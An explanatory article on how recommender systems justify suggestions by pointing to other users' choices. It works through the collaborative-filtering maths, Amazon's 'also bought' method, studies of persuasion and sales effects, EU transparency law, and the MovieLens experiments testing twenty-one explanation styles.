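# "Users like you also chose": how recommender systems explain suggestions by other people's choices, and what the explanations do to users

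## What the statements say and how they are computed

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, books or news articles, to suggest to a person. Online shops, streaming services and news apps use these systems because their catalogues are too long for anyone to read through. Many show a short reason beside each suggestion, often one that points to what other people chose or liked, such as "customers who bought this also bought", "people who like this also like" or "three of your friends like this". These reasons are called social-proof explanations, after social proof, the psychological term for the habit of judging what is right by looking at what others do.

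Most recommendations come from two families of methods. Content-based filtering suggests items with features similar to those of items the person liked, such as another film by the same director or an article that uses many of the same words. Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the recorded choices or ratings of many people, ignoring what the items contain. It assumes that users who agree about some items will probably agree about others (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011, *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*). Jurafsky (2020), in *Recommender Systems & Collaborative Filtering*, lists weaknesses of both. Content-based filtering never recommends items outside a user's existing profile and makes no use of other people's judgement of quality. Collaborative filtering cannot suggest an item that nobody has rated, works poorly for users with no history, and tends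 to recommend popular items. Hybrid systems combine the two methods to offset these weaknesses, so a statement about other people's choices may describe only part of a hybrid's calculation.

Collaborative filtering starts with a large table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty because most people have never rated most things. A filled cell may hold a star rating, or only the fact that the user bought the item. A shop that records only purchases can honestly print "customers who bought this", but printing "people who like this" assumes that buying means liking. Jurafsky's lecture describes treating a purchase, or a video watched to the end, as a high rating. It presents this as a standard way to gather data, since few users rate anything.

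### Which people the statements point to

Some statements refer to neighbours, who are other users whose past ratings or choices resemble those of the person receiving the suggestion. That person did not choose these neighbours and usually cannot find out who they are. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) introduced the first automated system of this kind, which predicted how much people would like articles on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards. Raters signed with pseudonyms, and readers did not need to know whose ratings a prediction used. This protects privacy, but nobody can check the phrase "people like you" by asking those people.

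Buyers of a single item are a looser group. Amazon generates "customers who bought this also bought" by comparing items according to who bought them, so the customers it mentions may have only one product in common with the reader. "People who like this also like" similarly defines its group by a liking for one item. Both this statement and "people with your taste loved this" are user-based, meaning that they refer to people who share a taste, however limited. "Similar to this item" is item-based because it refers to a similarity between items. The difference is partly one of wording, because a system can calculate how similar two items are from the people who liked both.

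Friends are the one group the reader can recognise. Before GroupLens, some of its designers tried a news program in which readers endorsed articles under their real names, so that others could select everything a friend had endorsed. The trial, at a Schlumberger research laboratory, suggested that seven people were too few to get the full benefit. The designers also expected that some people in a larger group would be less willing to use their real names. A friend may also have quite different taste in films from the reader.

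Finally, some statements refer to everyone's choices, as in "most popular" or "top 10". These lists need no personal data and look the same to every visitor. Resnick and colleagues contrast their system with one that combined all ratings of an article into a single score for all readers.

A phrase like "users like you also chose" doesn't specify whether those users have a history similar to yours or only once bought one of the same products.

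### From ratings to "people like you loved D"

User-based collaborative filtering fits the wording "people like you" more closely than other methods do. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2002), in *An Empirical Analysis of Design Choices in Neighborhood-Based Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, divide it into three steps: weight all other users by their similarity to the person, select some of them as neighbours, and combine the neighbours' ratings into a prediction. In an invented example with four users, Ana has rated films A, B and C but has not seen film D.

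| User | A | B | C | Mean of A, B, C | Correlation with Ana | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Dev | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 (opposite tastes) and 1 (the same pattern of likes and dislikes). For Ana, a, and another user, u, it is

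w(a,u) = Σ (r(a,i) − r̄(a)) × (r(u,i) − r̄(u)) / √( Σ (r(a,i) − r̄(a))² × Σ (r(u,i) − r̄(u))² )

where r(a,i) is Ana's rating of film i, r̄(a) is her mean rating, and the sums run over the films both people have rated. The top line compares how far each film sits above or below each person's own average. If both lean the same way the product is positive, and if they lean opposite ways it is negative. The bottom line only scales the result.

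Ana's three ratings deviate from her mean by 2, 0 and −2, and Ben's deviate from his by 1, 0 and −1. The products of their deviations add up to 4, the denominator is √(8 × 2) = 4, and the correlation is exactly 1. Ben's ratings are milder than Ana's, but he counts as a perfect match because the formula measures only the pattern. Carla's deviations are 2, −1 and −1, so her correlation with Ana is 6/√48, or 0.87. Dev likes what Ana dislikes, and their correlation is −1.

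Suppose the system keeps everyone with a positive correlation. Ben and Carla become Ana's neighbours and Dev drops out. The prediction for film D then starts from Ana's own mean and adds the neighbours' enthusiasm, weighted by similarity:

p(a,i) = r̄(a) + Σ w(a,u) × (r(u,i) − r̄(u)) / Σ |w(a,u)|

Ben's 5 is 2 above his mean and Carla's 4 is 1 above hers, so the prediction is 3 + (1 × 2 + 0.87 × 1)/(1 + 0.87), or about 4.5. The system puts film D at the top of Ana's page with the line "People like you loved D". The line is true, but it is based on two people and three shared films.

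Small design choices that Ana cannot see change the prediction. The means here cover only the three shared films; if the system uses each person's mean over everything they have rated, in both formulas, the prediction drops to 4.1. The original GroupLens also kept people who disagreed with the reader, giving them a negative weight instead of discarding them. Dev's dislike of film D would then count in its favour, and the prediction would rise to about 4.7. Roughly two fifths of the increase above Ana's average would come from Dev, who is quite unlike her and hated the film, so "people like you loved D" would only partly explain why the system chose it.

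### How alike the neighbours really are

Three shared films are weak evidence of shared taste, and Herlocker and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 100,000 ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, hid ten ratings per user, and tested how closely different versions of the method could predict them. Neighbours who matched a user well on only three to five films were often "terrible predictors". To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the correlation by n/50 whenever two people shared fewer than 50 films, where n is the number shared.

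With this correction, Ben's weight falls from 1 to 0.06. Ana's prediction stays the same because Carla's weight shrinks by the same factor, which cancels out. But a stranger with 50 films in common with Ana and a correlation of only 0.3 would now have five times Ben's weight. Larger groups of neighbours also did better in the experiment, and the researchers suggest using 20 to 50 neighbours for most real systems.

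Choosing similar users improved the predictions only slightly. Predictions based on each film's average rating were off by 0.835 of a star on average. Using everyone's ratings, corrected for harsh and generous raters, reduced the error to 0.784. Using only the 60 most similar users reduced it to 0.751, about 4 per cent lower. Average error may understate how much similar users help when a system has to find a handful of good films among thousands, and people mostly rate films they expected to like. Still, on these figures, a good part of a prediction credited to "people like you" came from how much people in general liked the film. Herlocker and colleagues also report that very high correlations were rare among pairs of users who had rated more than 20 of the same films, even in the full MovieLens database of some 80,000 users.

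Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier study that cast doubt on the underlying assumption, because the preferences of its five newswire readers hardly correlated. They reply that five people is a small sample, and that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes. GroupLens therefore kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion board. Similarity in this sense depends on the subject, so a neighbour for crime novels may be useless for cookery books. Some later methods do not use neighbours at all. Matrix factorisation, for example, predicts a rating by multiplying learned lists of numbers for the user and the item.

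### Social proof

A shop might show these statements even if they carried no information, because people tend to follow other people. In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini calls this "social proof" and makes it one of his principles of persuasion. According to the principle, the more people believe an idea, the more correct it seems. He argues that the effect is strongest when people are unsure and the situation is ambiguous, which roughly describes someone looking at the poster of an unknown film.

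In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three* (2007), Cialdini says that other people's choices influence us more when there are more of those people and when they are similar to us. He tested hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, and a sign saying that most previous guests in the room had reused theirs worked much better than the others. In a 1982 experiment, door-to-door fundraisers showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given, and residents were more likely to give when the list was longer. As evidence for similarity, he cites a 1960s study in which New Yorkers were very likely to return a lost wallet if they learned that another New Yorker had tried to return it, but a foreigner's attempt did not have this effect.

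"People like you loved D" combines both amplifiers, number and similarity. "Most popular" has only number, and a friend's name has similarity but hardly any number. But towels, donations and wallets are matters of proper conduct, where what other people do is a large part of the right answer. Whether Ana will enjoy film D depends on her own taste, so social proof should probably be more reliable at getting her to press play than at predicting whether she will like the film.

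People in a crowd may also be copying one another. *Influence* describes experiments in which smoke seeped from under a door. The smoke was reported by 75 per cent of people who were alone, 38 per cent of groups of three, and 10 per cent of groups in which two members had been secretly told to ignore it. Each person took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong, though the others were looking around for evidence too. A recommender system can create a similar loop. A customer buys a book because of a suggestion, the purchase enters the records, and the next customer sees a stronger suggestion. Resnick and colleagues foresaw the opposite case, in which a few bad early ratings keep away the readers who would have rated an article highly and corrected the score.

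### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Whether an explanation is any good depends on what it is for. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims:

- transparency: show how the system arrives at its suggestions
- scrutability: let people correct the system when it has misjudged them
- trust: make people more confident in the system
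- effectiveness: help users make good decisions
- persuasiveness: win people over to trying or buying the item
- efficiency: shorten the time a decision takes
- satisfaction: make the system easier or more pleasant to use

The list is still in use; Tintarev (2023) presented the same seven aims in a lecture. Tintarev and Masthoff warn that the aims can conflict, and in particular that making an explanation more persuasive may make it less effective.

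Acceptance is a user's willingness to click on, try or buy what the system suggests, and it corresponds to the persuasiveness of an explanation. A common measure is the click-through rate, the share of people shown a suggestion who click on it.

Effectiveness here means how well an explanation lets a person predict their own later opinion of an item, which is narrower than helping them make good decisions. Tintarev and Masthoff measure it by having people rate an item from the explanation alone, try it, and rate it again. The closer the two ratings, the more effective the explanation. If the first rating is higher, the explanation made the item seem better than the person found it to be, even if it persuaded many people.

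Transparency involves both understanding and faithfulness, because users can misread a true reason. Understanding is how closely a user's idea of the system matches how it works. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) treats explanations as necessary for an accurate picture of the system, but they are hardly sufficient, since Ana could read "people like you loved D" and imagine hundreds of people who share her taste. Faithfulness is whether the stated reason is the reason the system picked the item. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) draws the same distinction between explanations, which honestly describe the mechanism, and justifications, which give a plausible reason that may have no connection with it. Users cannot judge faithfulness from what they see, so someone has to compare the stated reason with the computation.

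Users also have trouble telling the other aims apart. Balog and Radlinski asked paid volunteers to recommend films to strangers and write explanations, each with one of the seven aims in mind. The strangers then scored the explanations on all seven. The scores were largely correlated, with satisfaction linked to many of the other aims and scrutability more independent. So when people report that an explanation helped them decide, they may mean little more than that they liked it. Comparing their ratings of a film before and after watching it is better evidence of effectiveness.

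An example from Tintarev and Masthoff shows that an explanation can be effective without being faithful. Suppose film D is a comedy, and instead of mentioning people like Ben and Carla, the system tells Ana, "It is a funny comedy." She expects to like it a good deal, watches it, and likes it about as much as she expected. The explanation was effective, but it was unfaithful because the system picked the film using other users' ratings and had no information about whether it was funny.

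## Amazon's "customers who bought this also bought"

Amazon's product pages carry the best-known social-proof explanation, and the method behind it finds related products rather than similar customers. Linden, Smith and York described it in 2003 in *Amazon.com Recommendations* as item-to-item collaborative filtering. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, the journal that published the article chose it in 2017 as the one from its first twenty years that had best stood the test of time.

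### Matching products instead of customers

A user-based system has to compare Ana with every other user to find her neighbours. Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products in 2003, while the MovieLens data that researchers were using at the time covered 35,000 users and 3,000 films. Linden and colleagues note that many shops need recommendations within half a second.

They considered several shortcuts and found that each made the suggestions worse. If the system compares Ana with only a sample of customers, the neighbours it finds will be less like her. If it leaves out rarely bought products, it can never suggest them. Sorting customers into segments treats everyone in a segment as alike. Searching for products with the same author, director or subject tends to give lists that are too general, such as best-selling drama DVDs, or too narrow, such as every book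 by one writer.

Amazon instead did most of the computation in advance. For each product in the catalogue, its program finds every customer who bought it and records what else each of them bought. It then gives a similarity score to each pair of products that share at least one buyer, and uses the scores to build a table that lists the most similar products for each item. Building the table takes a long time, but customers don't have to wait for it.

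On a product page, a shop can use this table to look up the product and show related ones. On a personal page, it can look up everything the customer has bought or rated, merge the results, and suggest the most popular or most strongly related items. Linden and colleagues report good suggestions from as few as two or three past purchases. In 2003, Amazon's "Your Recommendations" page also let customers see why the system had suggested an item and rate their earlier purchases, which gave them some way to correct its suggestions.

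The article suggests scoring similarity with the cosine, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each product's list has one entry per customer, which is 1 if that customer bought the product and 0 if not. The cosine is then the number of customers who bought both products, divided by the square root of (buyers of the first × buyers of the second). It is 0 if nobody bought both, and 1 if exactly the same people bought each.

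### A telescope, a novel and a star atlas

Very popular products cause trouble for any method that counts shared buyers. Suppose 1,000 of a shop's customers have bought a telescope, and each has made ten other purchases. Of these customers, 270 bought a bestselling novel and 80 bought a star atlas, so the novel ranks first by raw count. But the novel makes up 3 per cent of the shop's sales, so many customers in any group of a thousand would have bought it.

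Smith and Linden (2017), in *Two Decades of Recommender Systems at Amazon.com*, correct for this by estimating how many buyers of product X would have bought product Y by chance:

E(X,Y) = Σ [1 − (1 − P(Y))^n(c)]

The sum runs over every customer c who bought X. P(Y) is Y's share of all the shop's purchases, and n(c) is the number of other things c bought. The chance that one purchase is something other than Y is 1 − P(Y). Raising this to the power n(c) gives the chance that none of those purchases was Y, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one was.

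For the novel, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ is 0.263, so about 263 of the 1,000 would buy it by chance alone. The actual number, 270, is hardly higher. The atlas makes up 0.1 per cent of purchases, so about 10 would buy it by chance, but 80 did.

The formula uses each customer's number of purchases because people who buy a lot are more likely to have bought any given product. Someone with 100 other purchases has a 95 per cent chance of having bought the novel, compared with 26 per cent for someone with ten. If telescope buyers happened to shop a lot, a formula that ignored this would overstate their interest in nearly every product in the catalogue.

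The shop still has to turn the actual number N and the expected number E into a score. Smith and Linden discuss three ways to do this. A third invented product, a booklet about lunar craters, helps to show how they differ. It makes up 0.0002 per cent of purchases, and two of the telescope buyers own it.

| Product | N | E | N − E | (N − E)/E | (N − E)/√E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 270 | 263 | 7 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
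| Star atlas | 80 | 10 | 70 | 7 | 22 |
| Crater booklet | 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 99 | 14 |

The plain difference, N − E, favours popular products. If 350 telescope buyers had bought the novel, the difference would be 87 and the novel would beat the atlas, even though telescope buyers would have bought it only a third more often than chance would predict. Dividing by E favours rarely bought products, so two sales are enough to put the booklet far ahead. The score in the last column divides by the square root of E and puts the atlas first. Smith and Linden give it as an example of a score that strikes a balance.

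The cosine only partly corrects for a product's popularity, because it doesn't subtract the shared buyers that chance would produce. If the shop has a million customers who have each made ten purchases, the atlas gets a cosine of 0.025 with the telescope and the novel gets 0.017. The atlas rightly ranks higher, but the gap is small, and the novel would score 0.016 even if it had no connection to telescopes.

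"Customers who bought this also bought" is true of all three products, even though 920 of the 1,000 telescope buyers did not buy the atlas. It would still be true if the shop ranked the products by raw count and put the novel first. The label describes the data the system used, so it is more faithful than an invented reason, but it omits the comparison that put the atlas above the novel. "Telescope buyers bought this eight times as often as expected by chance" would be more exact.

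### One product in common

Ana's neighbours in the earlier example had rated three of the same films as her, but someone who is only looking at the telescope has not yet bought what the customers in the sentence bought. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied these lists on Amazon in 2013 and 2014, and describe them as specific to the product page but not personalised to the visitor. An experienced astronomer and an aunt looking for a birthday present would have seen the same atlas with the same explanation.

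The personal page uses more of the customer's history, but it doesn't look for similar customers either. Someone who has bought a telescope and a bread tin may see a star atlas because telescope buyers bought one, and rye flour because bread-tin buyers did. This can happen even if no other customer has bought both a telescope and a bread tin.

Even specialists can read more into the label than it says. In *When do Recommender Systems Work the Best?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2016) tested a panel headed "People who purchased this item also purchased", which used an item-to-item method. They write that the panel should work well for products people buy for pleasure because it draws on the purchases of consumers similar to the shopper and signals this clearly. But an item-to-item method never measures how similar two shoppers are. If researchers who worked with the panel thought it relied on similar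 shoppers, many shoppers probably think so too.

### How a suggestion feeds on itself

A product's small lead over a rival can grow because purchases prompted by a list are added to the records used to build it. Suppose the atlas, with its 80 buyers, has the last place on the telescope page. A rival atlas that sells equally well overall has 78 buyers among the telescope owners and just misses the list. If the list persuades 20 more of the next 1,000 telescope buyers to buy the first atlas, it will have 100 buyers in that group, while the rival will still have 78. The first atlas's score will rise from 22.2 to about 28.5, and the rival's will stay at 21.6. The first atlas will then look like a much better match for the telescope, though its gain came from being on the list.

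The correction for chance doesn't remove this effect. It subtracts only the purchases that telescope buyers would make if they shopped like everyone else, which don't include purchases prompted by the telescope page. A shop could hide the list from some visitors and count only those visitors' purchases, but it would lose the sales that the list would have generated.

Gaughran, who writes advice for self-published authors, says that experienced authors watch the "also bought" strip closely because it shows which books Amazon connects with theirs and affects what Amazon recommends next. He says the strip usually changes twice a week. Vappingo's *Amazon Book Recommendations* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools to authors, warns that a discount can distort the strip by attracting many readers who would never have bought the book at full price. The book may then appear for a while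 beside titles it has little in common with.

### Paid rows that look like the others

Sellers can also pay for a place on the page. Amazon tells authors that under its Sponsored Products scheme, advertisers choose how much to bid for a click and pay only when a customer clicks. Hidden Gems Books, an author services company, says that Amazon moved the "also bought" row to the bottom of its book pages around 2019. A row titled "Products related to this item", which looked almost the same, took its old place.

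Amalyze, which sells software to Amazon sellers, lists the rows on a typical product page from the top:

- "Sponsored Products related to this item", a row of advertisements directly under the main image
- "Frequently Bought Together", which it says rests on about 90 days of purchases
- "Products related to this item (Sponsored)", another row of advertisements
- "Customers who viewed this item also viewed", an unpaid row

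If Hidden Gems Books and Amalyze are right, shoppers now see paid suggestions before unpaid ones. But both are outside observers with something to sell, and Amazon changes its pages often, so the order may differ between products.

The titles Amalyze lists for paid rows don't mention other customers, so they are not social-proof explanations. They describe the products only as "related", which is an item-based statement, and the word "Sponsored" is the only sign that someone paid. A shopper who has learned over the years that a row of covers in this spot shows what other readers bought could easily miss that word. The paid row could then benefit from the old row's social proof.

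### The labels in 2026

Amazon uses several labels, and they refer to different groups of people. Amazon's *Merchandising Tips*, a help page for authors, listed four in October 2025: "Customers Who Bought This Item Also Bought", "Customers with Similar Searches Purchased", "Frequently Bought Together" and "More Items to Consider". Vappingo's guide, updated in September 2026, still attributes three of them to Amazon, including "also bought", so that label seems to have survived into 2026, at least for books.

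"Customers with Similar Searches Purchased" comes closest to describing the reader as similar to other customers, though only in what they searched for. "Frequently Bought Together" is about products and doesn't mention customers. "More Items to Consider" gives no reason for the suggestions.

Amazon now bases its suggestions on much more than purchases. It said in 2026 that it personalises nearly every part of shopping in its store, using a customer's purchases, searches, saved lists, product reviews and conversations with its AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping. A customer who tells the assistant what foods their cat likes best may get suggestions for treats in those flavours. A page called "About You" lets customers see and correct these details, or remove any they don't want Amazon to use.

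The "also bought" label may be less faithful now than when Sharma and colleagues studied the rows, because the rows may no longer be the same for everyone. According to Vappingo, two shoppers may see different rows because Amazon can use their history, location and device, and Amazon doesn't disclose its exact models and weights. If Amazon uses the reader's own searches to choose among the "also bought" products, the label cites other people's purchases but omits the reader's data. That would be a larger omission than the one in the telescope example, where all the evidence came from purchases.

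### How much the lists sell

Estimates of what recommendations are worth to a shop often come from counting the sales attributed to them. A report by the consultancy McKinsey attributed 35 per cent of Amazon's sales to recommendations. Anuj Kumar, a business professor, called such estimates "hard to believe" in the University of Florida's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018). He points out that recommendations make products more visible but also draw attention away from the product the customer was already viewing.

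Counting clicks can also overstate how many visits the list causes. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a shopper looking for winter gloves who sees a winter hat in the list and clicks on it. A simple count attributes that visit to the list, although she might have searched for a hat anyway. This will happen often, because the recommendation method picks products that the same people tend to want.

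To separate the two kinds of click, the researchers looked for products that suddenly became popular while the products listed beside them did not. They had browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a Microsoft browser toolbar, covering 23 million visits to Amazon product pages over nine months. They found 4,774 surges, defined as days on which a product had at least five times its usual number of visits. They then discarded surges during which direct visits to a listed product, such as visits from a search, also changed much, because extra clicks between the two products may then reflect a wider interest in both. For example, when an author appears on television, people may look up all of that author's books.

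If visits to a page surge while interest in the listed products stays steady, any extra clicks should be caused by the list. Suppose a page normally has 100 visits and 12 clicks on its list each day. One day it has 1,100 visits and 42 clicks. The 1,000 extra visits brought 30 extra clicks, so the list causes a click on about 3 per cent of visits. On a normal day, the list therefore causes about 3 of the 12 clicks, and the other 9 visitors would probably have found the product some other way.

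These invented figures match the study's main result. The causal rate was about 3 per cent, and at most a quarter of clicks on "also bought" lists led to visits that would not have happened otherwise. By a simple count, roughly 30 per cent of visits to product pages came from recommendations of all kinds. If only a quarter of those visits depended on the recommendations, then recommendations would have caused about 8 per cent of all product-page visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which showed recommendations to some of its 600,000 visitors and hid them from others. Those who saw them viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages.

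The estimate depends on visitors during a surge behaving like ordinary ones. Someone who arrives to buy one book they heard about on television may browse less than a typical visitor, in which case the method would underestimate the list's effect on a normal day. The researchers found that people with a strong interest in the product's category were somewhat more common during surges, and that e-books were over-represented. The results hardly changed when they left out the Christmas season. They also argue that their figure is an upper limit in one respect, because shoppers would search harder if the whole site had no recommendations.

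The finding also suggests that the loop is weaker than click counts imply, since most people who click from the telescope to the atlas would probably have found it anyway. But the study covers only visits, because the toolbar could not identify purchases.

Lee and Hosanagar's experiment measured purchases. For two weeks in August 2013, a large North American retailer randomly assigned 184,375 new visitors to see product pages with or without the "People who purchased this item also purchased" panel. The panel raised the conversion rate, the share of product views that end in a purchase, by 5.9 per cent in relative terms. Visitors bought only 9,761 items in about 355,000 recorded product views, so the panel added perhaps one or two purchases per thousand views.

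The panel helped less with expensive items and more with products that had many reviews or long descriptions. It also helped more with things people buy for pleasure, such as toys and fashion, than with practical goods such as nappies and computer memory. High average ratings mattered less when the panel was present, perhaps because shoppers were using one form of social proof in place of another.

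The researchers had expected the panel to help most with products whose quality is hard to judge before buying, such as wine or films, because buyers of these rely more on other people's experience. They found no such difference. They suggest that knowing only what other people bought may tell shoppers too little, or that shoppers may doubt whether other customers share their taste.

Both studies compare having a list with not having one, so neither can separate the effect of the heading from the effect of showing suitable products. The same list might have sold just as much without the heading. Later field tests of wording on the Chinese app WeChat address this question more directly. Neither study asked buyers what they thought of their purchases, so the evidence here concerns acceptance, not effectiveness.

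### What European law requires

Two European Union laws apply to the reasons shops give for their suggestions. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must state the most significant criteria for choosing what to suggest, the reasons for the criteria's relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. The rule covers marketplaces with outside sellers but not shops that sell only their own stock.

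Article 27 requires a general account of the system but does not cover the short label beside each product. A platform could comply with a page that lists purchases, searches and popularity as criteria, and still print "customers who bought this also bought" beside a product.

Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) can apply to the label itself. It prohibits practices that deceive or are likely to deceive consumers about certain matters, including the trader's motives, and that would probably lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Even a factually correct statement can be misleading under this article if its overall presentation deceives. A shop that put "customers who bought this also bought" above a row of paid advertisements for products that no such customers had bought would be making a false claim. The telescope page is a harder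 case because its label is true. A complainant would have to show that the average shopper takes the label to mean "people like you", and that this belief affects what they buy. Lee and Hosanagar's experiment shows that a panel can change purchases, but it doesn't show that the heading causes the change.

Enforcement against marketplaces has so far focused on how they explain their recommender systems in general. In 2024 the European Commission asked Amazon for details about the transparency of its recommender systems and the choices it gives users who don't want profiling, EUbusiness reported. In June 2025 the Commission made a set of promises by AliExpress binding, including some about the transparency of its advertising and recommendations.

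Amazon had meanwhile sued to escape the EU's stricter rules for very large platforms, but the EU's General Court dismissed its case on 19 November 2025 (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). Those rules require independent audits and at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Amazon's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) names the accounting firm KPMG as the auditor of its European store. Such audits could in principle test whether explanations are faithful, because auditors, unlike shoppers, can ask to see how the system works.

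In Germany, consumer groups can bring such cases themselves. Brandstätter (2026), in *Amazon must improve recommender transparency and reporting tools, German court rules*, reports that a court partly upheld a complaint by the Bavarian consumer association and ordered Amazon to change how it presents information about its recommender systems. This appears to be the 29 July 2026 judgment of a higher regional court (OLG Bamberg, 2026), although the published version replaces the defendant's name with "X." The association had complained, among other things, that in the second half of 2024 the site did not adequately tell users the most important criteria for its recommendations. Amazon could probably satisfy such an order with clearer notices, without rewording its "also bought" labels. The court rejected the association's claim about recommendations without profiling for visitors who have not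 logged in, and allowed Amazon to appeal.

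## Twenty-one explanations tested on MovieLens

The shop experiments could not isolate the effect of the heading. More than a decade earlier, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl had tested the effect of the stated reason on the film site MovieLens. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), they kept the suggested film the same and changed only the reason given for it. They also ran a longer trial to test whether explanations help people choose films they enjoy.

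### One film, 21 reasons

The researchers asked 78 MovieLens users to imagine that they had a free evening and seven dollars for the cinema, but would go only if a film was worth seeing. MovieLens then recommended a film, with its title hidden, and gave a reason. Users marked how likely they were to go on a scale from 1 to 7, and did so for 21 different explanations. Every user judged every explanation, so the comparison didn't depend on one group being keener on films than another. These are 15 of the 21 results:

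| Explanation | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| Neighbours' ratings, histogram with three bars | 5.25 |
| MovieLens's past accuracy for this user | 5.19 |
| Neighbours' ratings, histogram with a bar per star | 5.09 |
| Neighbours' ratings, table | 4.97 |
| Similarity to other films the user had rated | 4.97 |
| Favourite actor or actress | 4.92 |
| Detailed description of the process | 4.64 |
| Number of neighbours | 4.60 |
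| No extra data, worded around the system | 4.53 |
| No extra data, worded around users | 4.51 |
| Complex graph of neighbours' ratings and similarity | 4.36 |
| Recommended by film critics | 4.21 |
| Closest neighbour's rating and percentage agreement | 4.21 |
| Number of neighbours and their average correlation | 4.08 |
| Average rating from all users | 3.94 |

The winning histogram was a bar chart with the neighbours sorted into three groups by rating. In an example from *The GroupLens Research Project*, a set of lecture slides (Konstan, 2001), 3 neighbours had given the film one or two stars, 7 had given it three, and 23 had given it four or five.

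Small gaps in the table could be due to chance. Users differed by about 1.3 points on a typical explanation, so with 78 people each mean could easily be off by 0.3, which is too much to rank the three-bar histogram above the past-accuracy figure or the five-bar version. A blogger who summarised the paper (*Resource 2*, 2008) was surprised that three bars beat five, but the difference is only 0.16. The gap of about 0.7 between the best histogram and the two versions with no extra data is much less likely to be due to chance.

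Hiding the title stopped users from relying on what they already knew about the film, but it also left them with little besides the explanation. On a real site they would see a title, a poster and a cast list, and might have heard of the film from a friend. If Cialdini is right that other people's choices influence us most when we are unsure, the experiment probably made the neighbours' ratings look more influential than they would be on an ordinary page. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do with imaginary money.

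### The sentence and the bar chart

The two explanations with no extra data were the closest in the experiment to a plain "people like you" label. One was worded around the system and the other around users. They scored 4.53 and 4.51, so mentioning users made no visible difference. Showing how those users had rated the film did raise the score.

The paper's results identify these two sentences only by their focus. Their exact wording would be useful, because "other users recommend this" and "people with your taste loved this" make quite different claims. The researchers had put all 21 screens on the web, but according to *Resource 2* the link was dead by January 2008.

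Wording may still matter despite the near-tie. A study of 78 people could easily miss a real difference of a fifth of a point, and an effect that small might matter to a shop with millions of visitors. The participants had also rated films on MovieLens themselves, so some would have known without being told that the site used other people's ratings.

*Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles* (2018) credits the experiment with showing that the "user" style of explanation, which describes the neighbours, improves acceptance. It gives Amazon's "Customers who bought item X also bought" as an example of this style. But Amazon's sentence contains no ratings, so it is more like the bare wording, which scored 4.51, than the histogram, which scored 5.25. The experiment gives no reason to expect Amazon's sentence to share the histogram's advantage.

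Telling users how many neighbours the system had found also did little by itself. Its mean was 4.60, which is 0.07 above the system-centred sentence. Users learned how many people the system had consulted, but not whether any of them liked the film. Cialdini's fundraisers showed residents a list of people who had already given, so everyone on the list was an example to follow. Of the MovieLens explanations, only the displays of ratings gave users that kind of information.

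The average rating from all users did worst of the 21, well below giving no data. It is the simplest form of social proof and draws on the most people. It may have done badly partly because an average is not personal, and partly because an average can make the same ratings sound less favourable. The 33 neighbours in Konstan's example could have an average anywhere from 3.5 to 4.3 stars, depending on the exact ratings within each of the three groups. "3.5 stars" sounds like a passable film, while "23 out of 33 gave it four or five stars" sounds like a good one, though both could describe the same ratings.

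Grouping the bars helps in the same way, since it combines mild approval and enthusiasm in one tall column. A recommender system that predicts from neighbours' ratings will also mostly suggest films those neighbours liked, so nearly every suggestion will come with a favourable histogram. The histograms therefore can't help users much in choosing between the suggested films.

### Why a correlation of 0.4 looked weak

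The mean response fell from 4.60 to 4.08 when the explanation gave the neighbours' average correlation as well as their number. The average correlation was 0.4, which Herlocker and colleagues considered strong for film ratings, but users apparently did not. Someone who has never worked with correlations may well read 0.4 as 40 per cent or four out of ten, and wonder why the system relies on people who match them so poorly.

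A correlation is not a percentage of agreement. It is 0 when two people's tastes are unrelated, so 0.4 is a good distance above nothing. If ratings follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that two people fall on the same side of their own averages for a given film is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is their correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0 this gives 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. For r = 0.4 it gives 63 per cent.

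One neighbour who is right 63 per cent of the time is not much of a guide, but the system combines many. Suppose that Ana has n neighbours who each correlate with her at r, and who also correlate with one another at r. Their average opinion then correlates with hers at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 33 neighbours and r = 0.4, the result is 0.62, and the neighbours' average falls on the same side as Ana's opinion about 71 per cent of the time. Averaging partly cancels out the neighbours' individual quirks but keeps the taste they share with Ana. A user who sees only "0.4" learns how well a typical neighbour predicts their opinion, but not how much better the group predicts it.

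Correlations for real predictions in this period were not much higher than 0.4. Konstan reports a seven-week trial of GroupLens in which 250 Usenet readers rated articles. The system's personal predictions had a correlation with readers' ratings of 0.62 in a humour group, 0.55 in a group about the Linux operating system and 0.33 in a recipe group. He presents these figures as proof that the method works, because predictions from the average rating did worse in all three groups. A correlation of 0.4 for a typical neighbour was therefore respectable, but someone would need to know comparable figures to see that.

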